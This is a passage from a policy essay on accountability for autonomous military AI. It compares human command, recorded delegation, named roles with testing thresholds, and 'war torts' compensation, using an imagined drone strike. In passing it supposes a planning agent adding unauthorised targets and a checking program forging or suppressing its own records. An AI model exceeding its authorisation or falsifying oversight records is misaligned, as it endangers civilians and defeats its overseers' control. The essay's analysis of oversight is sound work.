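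A government can also keep complete records and show them to nobody, as the families in Minab have reason to know. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes that governments notify their legislatures within 72 hours, using records of who authorised the deployment and who gave the command. The scheme would be non-binding and exclude defensive tools, so a government that wanted to avoid disclosure could ignore it or describe a swarm as defensive. National parliaments could make notification binding by writing the deadline into law.

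In an EU operation using recorded delegation, each state would keep a registry of its own systems. An agreement between the states would set out their national caveats, which both states' software would apply. An inquiry could then quickly see whether a Dutch drone had broken a Dutch restriction. But the drone's Accountable Officer might be in The Hague while the colonel who gave the order was German, and the design does not specify which of them should answer to the farmer's family.

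### Named roles, audits and thresholds

Chateigner's proposal of September 2026 addresses who should have kept an unreliable planning agent out of the war, which the previous two proposals do not settle. It combines named accountability roles, audits and thresholds that a system must meet before deployment. The European Defence Agency's scheme also lists roles, but organisations can fill many of them. For the swarm, an army might name one officer to answer for testing, another for approving deployment and a third for the mission.

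Chateigner tests the proposal by counterfactual analysis of eight cases from 1988 to 2025, asking whether the outcome of each would have been different if the safeguards had been in place. This is a reasonable way to start when no army has tried such a scheme, and it requires the proposer to say which safeguard would have changed the outcome.

The method cannot show that the safeguards would work in future. An analyst who knows how a case ended also knows which warning mattered, while the people involved had to pick it out from many. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often the safeguards would fail, or how often they would stop a lawful attack that could have saved lives. The analyst also has to assume that people would have used the safeguards properly, but the crew of the *Vincennes* had correct data on the Iranian airliner in 1988 and misread them under stress.

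The Minab strike falls outside the period Chateigner covers, so it is a rough independent check. If CNN's sources are right, commanders bypassed warnings that their data were old, and they might have bypassed another threshold too. Requiring a named officer to sign for each bypassed warning would probably have made more difference, at least to the inquiry.

Checking that an agent meets a threshold also takes many tests. Suppose the ministry will deploy the planning agent only if it adds unauthorised targets in fewer than 1 per cent of missions. The ministry would need about 300 test missions without such a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the agent meets this threshold, because an agent that failed in exactly 1 per cent of missions would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row. If engineers change the model, the count should start again.

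American practice is moving the other way. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, criticises a mandate to deploy new models within 30 days, a deadline that would require ten tests a day to complete 300. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorised to supply advanced AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

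A US Senate bill would write thresholds into law. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), the Pentagon could use AI for lethal targeting only if an under secretary of defense or the country's second-highest military officer approved it in writing. Approval would require realistic testing, a legal review, procedures for trained operators, logs and monitoring after deployment. Congress would receive 15 days' notice or, in extraordinary circumstances, be notified within 48 hours after deployment began.

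The main difficulty with assigning responsibility to named roles is that a captain, unlike a senior official, often cannot refuse a system without fearing for the next promotion. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European policy think tank cep, warns of human oversight that satisfies the rules in name while incentives, automation bias and opaque software undermine it.

Defenders of named roles can reply that the named officer can also be given powers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists what an overseer needs, including a clear right to override the system, training on examples of its errors, and information about its confidence and limits at the moment of decision. Overriding the system must also not harm the officer's career, even where superiors measure how much work gets done. The officer in Gaza whose superiors shouted for more targets lacked at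 least that protection. An auditor can check for it quite easily by counting how often the named officer has said no and looking at what happened afterwards.

Another defence of naming a person accepts that this person may have had little control. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* argues that existing forms of accountability do not cover some acts of autonomous weapons, and proposes "imputed accountability" to identify who ought to answer for them. Like strict moral answerability, this could justify a duty to explain but not punishment.

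### Payment without proof of fault

The farmer's family may care more about how they will live without him than about the colonel's state of mind. Under Crootof's proposal for "war torts" (a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation), states would have to pay for civilian harm they cause in war, even if the attack was lawful. The family would have to show that the state's drone caused the deaths, but would not need to prove that anyone had been careless or explain why the planning agent searched for lorries.

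State liability is the only one of the four proposals that reliably helps when everyone has behaved well. It avoids arguments about how to divide the blame among the colonel, the captain and the engineers, since the state pays for all of them, but by design it does not identify a responsible person.

Compensation could be difficult to collect. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) examines 11 cyber operations that governments or major technology companies had publicly attributed to a state, and finds almost no compensation. Responsibility was clearest in these cases, so victims of a disputed drone strike could expect even less. States can also refuse to pay on grounds of sovereignty.

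The states most likely to owe money may also be the least likely to accept such a system. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) notes that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. Russia has opposed new rules on such weapons in Geneva and is unlikely to volunteer to pay when they malfunction or hit the wrong target.

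A state that pays promptly may still use the payment to end the matter. According to the Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026), victims have a right to an independent hearing and an end to the violence, as well as to reparations. Payment could also become a price for killing. Suppose an extra check costs €40,000 per mission and prevents one civilian death in every 25 missions, or €1 million per life saved. If the state pays €200,000 for each death, a ministry that looked only at its budget would skip the check.

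Civil and criminal liability exist side by side in ordinary life, so a state could pay the family at once and still prosecute an officer who had acted criminally. A quick payment may make an honest inquiry easier, because the state no longer saves money by denying what happened. But this works only if payment does not depend on the family's silence. Liability without fault is much harder to defend when someone could go to prison, and Scharf and Bazzy (2026) reject it as the solution for criminal cases in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*.

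The table compares what each proposal would do about the tanker.

| Proposal | Main record | Who answers | What could stop the drone during jamming | Who pays the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human command | The colonel's intent, limits and accepted risk | The colonel | Limits set before launch, if the software follows them | Depends on existing law |
| Recorded delegation | Each delegation, check and approval | The colonel by name, and the ministry as legal person | The chip in the drone | Depends on existing law |
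| Named roles, audits and thresholds | Test results, audits and the holder of each post | The officers responsible for testing, approval and the mission | Nothing new, but an officer could have refused to deploy the swarm | Depends on existing law |
| War torts | Evidence of the harm and of whose drone caused it | The state | Nothing | The state |

The proposals are compatible, and a careful army would combine them. Recorded delegation would do the most to prevent this strike, provided the chip worked, and war torts would help the family most afterwards.

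### What armed forces have adopted

Australia has adopted a simple version of the named role. According to Blycha and colleagues, its Department of Defence requires each function that uses AI to have an Accountable Officer, a known person who answers for what the function does and decides. Officers must document each delegation and each transfer of accountability, and be able to trace how a system's inputs relate to its outputs. They also choose the form of human control. The Cove finds that this policy, published in March 2026, sets principles but no operational standard, so it does not specify how much checking is enough.

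No armed force is known to have adopted the registry. Blycha and colleagues have begun simulations on a supercomputer but have no results yet. Their worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they have left lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They also list threats they have not fully analysed, including a checking program that forges or suppresses its own records.

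Meaningful human command builds on doctrine that many armies already use, but Hepworth and colleagues illustrate its extension to machines with an imagined operation, not a field trial. In a related study, *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) examined whether the Royal Netherlands Army could use an academic framework for human oversight of autonomous weapons, and found that nobody had tested the framework in a military setting.

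In the United States, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. In November, Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence that it had done so.

War torts remain a proposal, although governments sometimes pay without admitting liability, as Germany did for families of the Kunduz dead.

A European defence ministry could copy the Australian rule by internal order, without waiting for agreement in Brussels or Geneva. It would need to add a minimum time for an officer to examine a recommendation and a guarantee that refusing one will not damage the officer's career.
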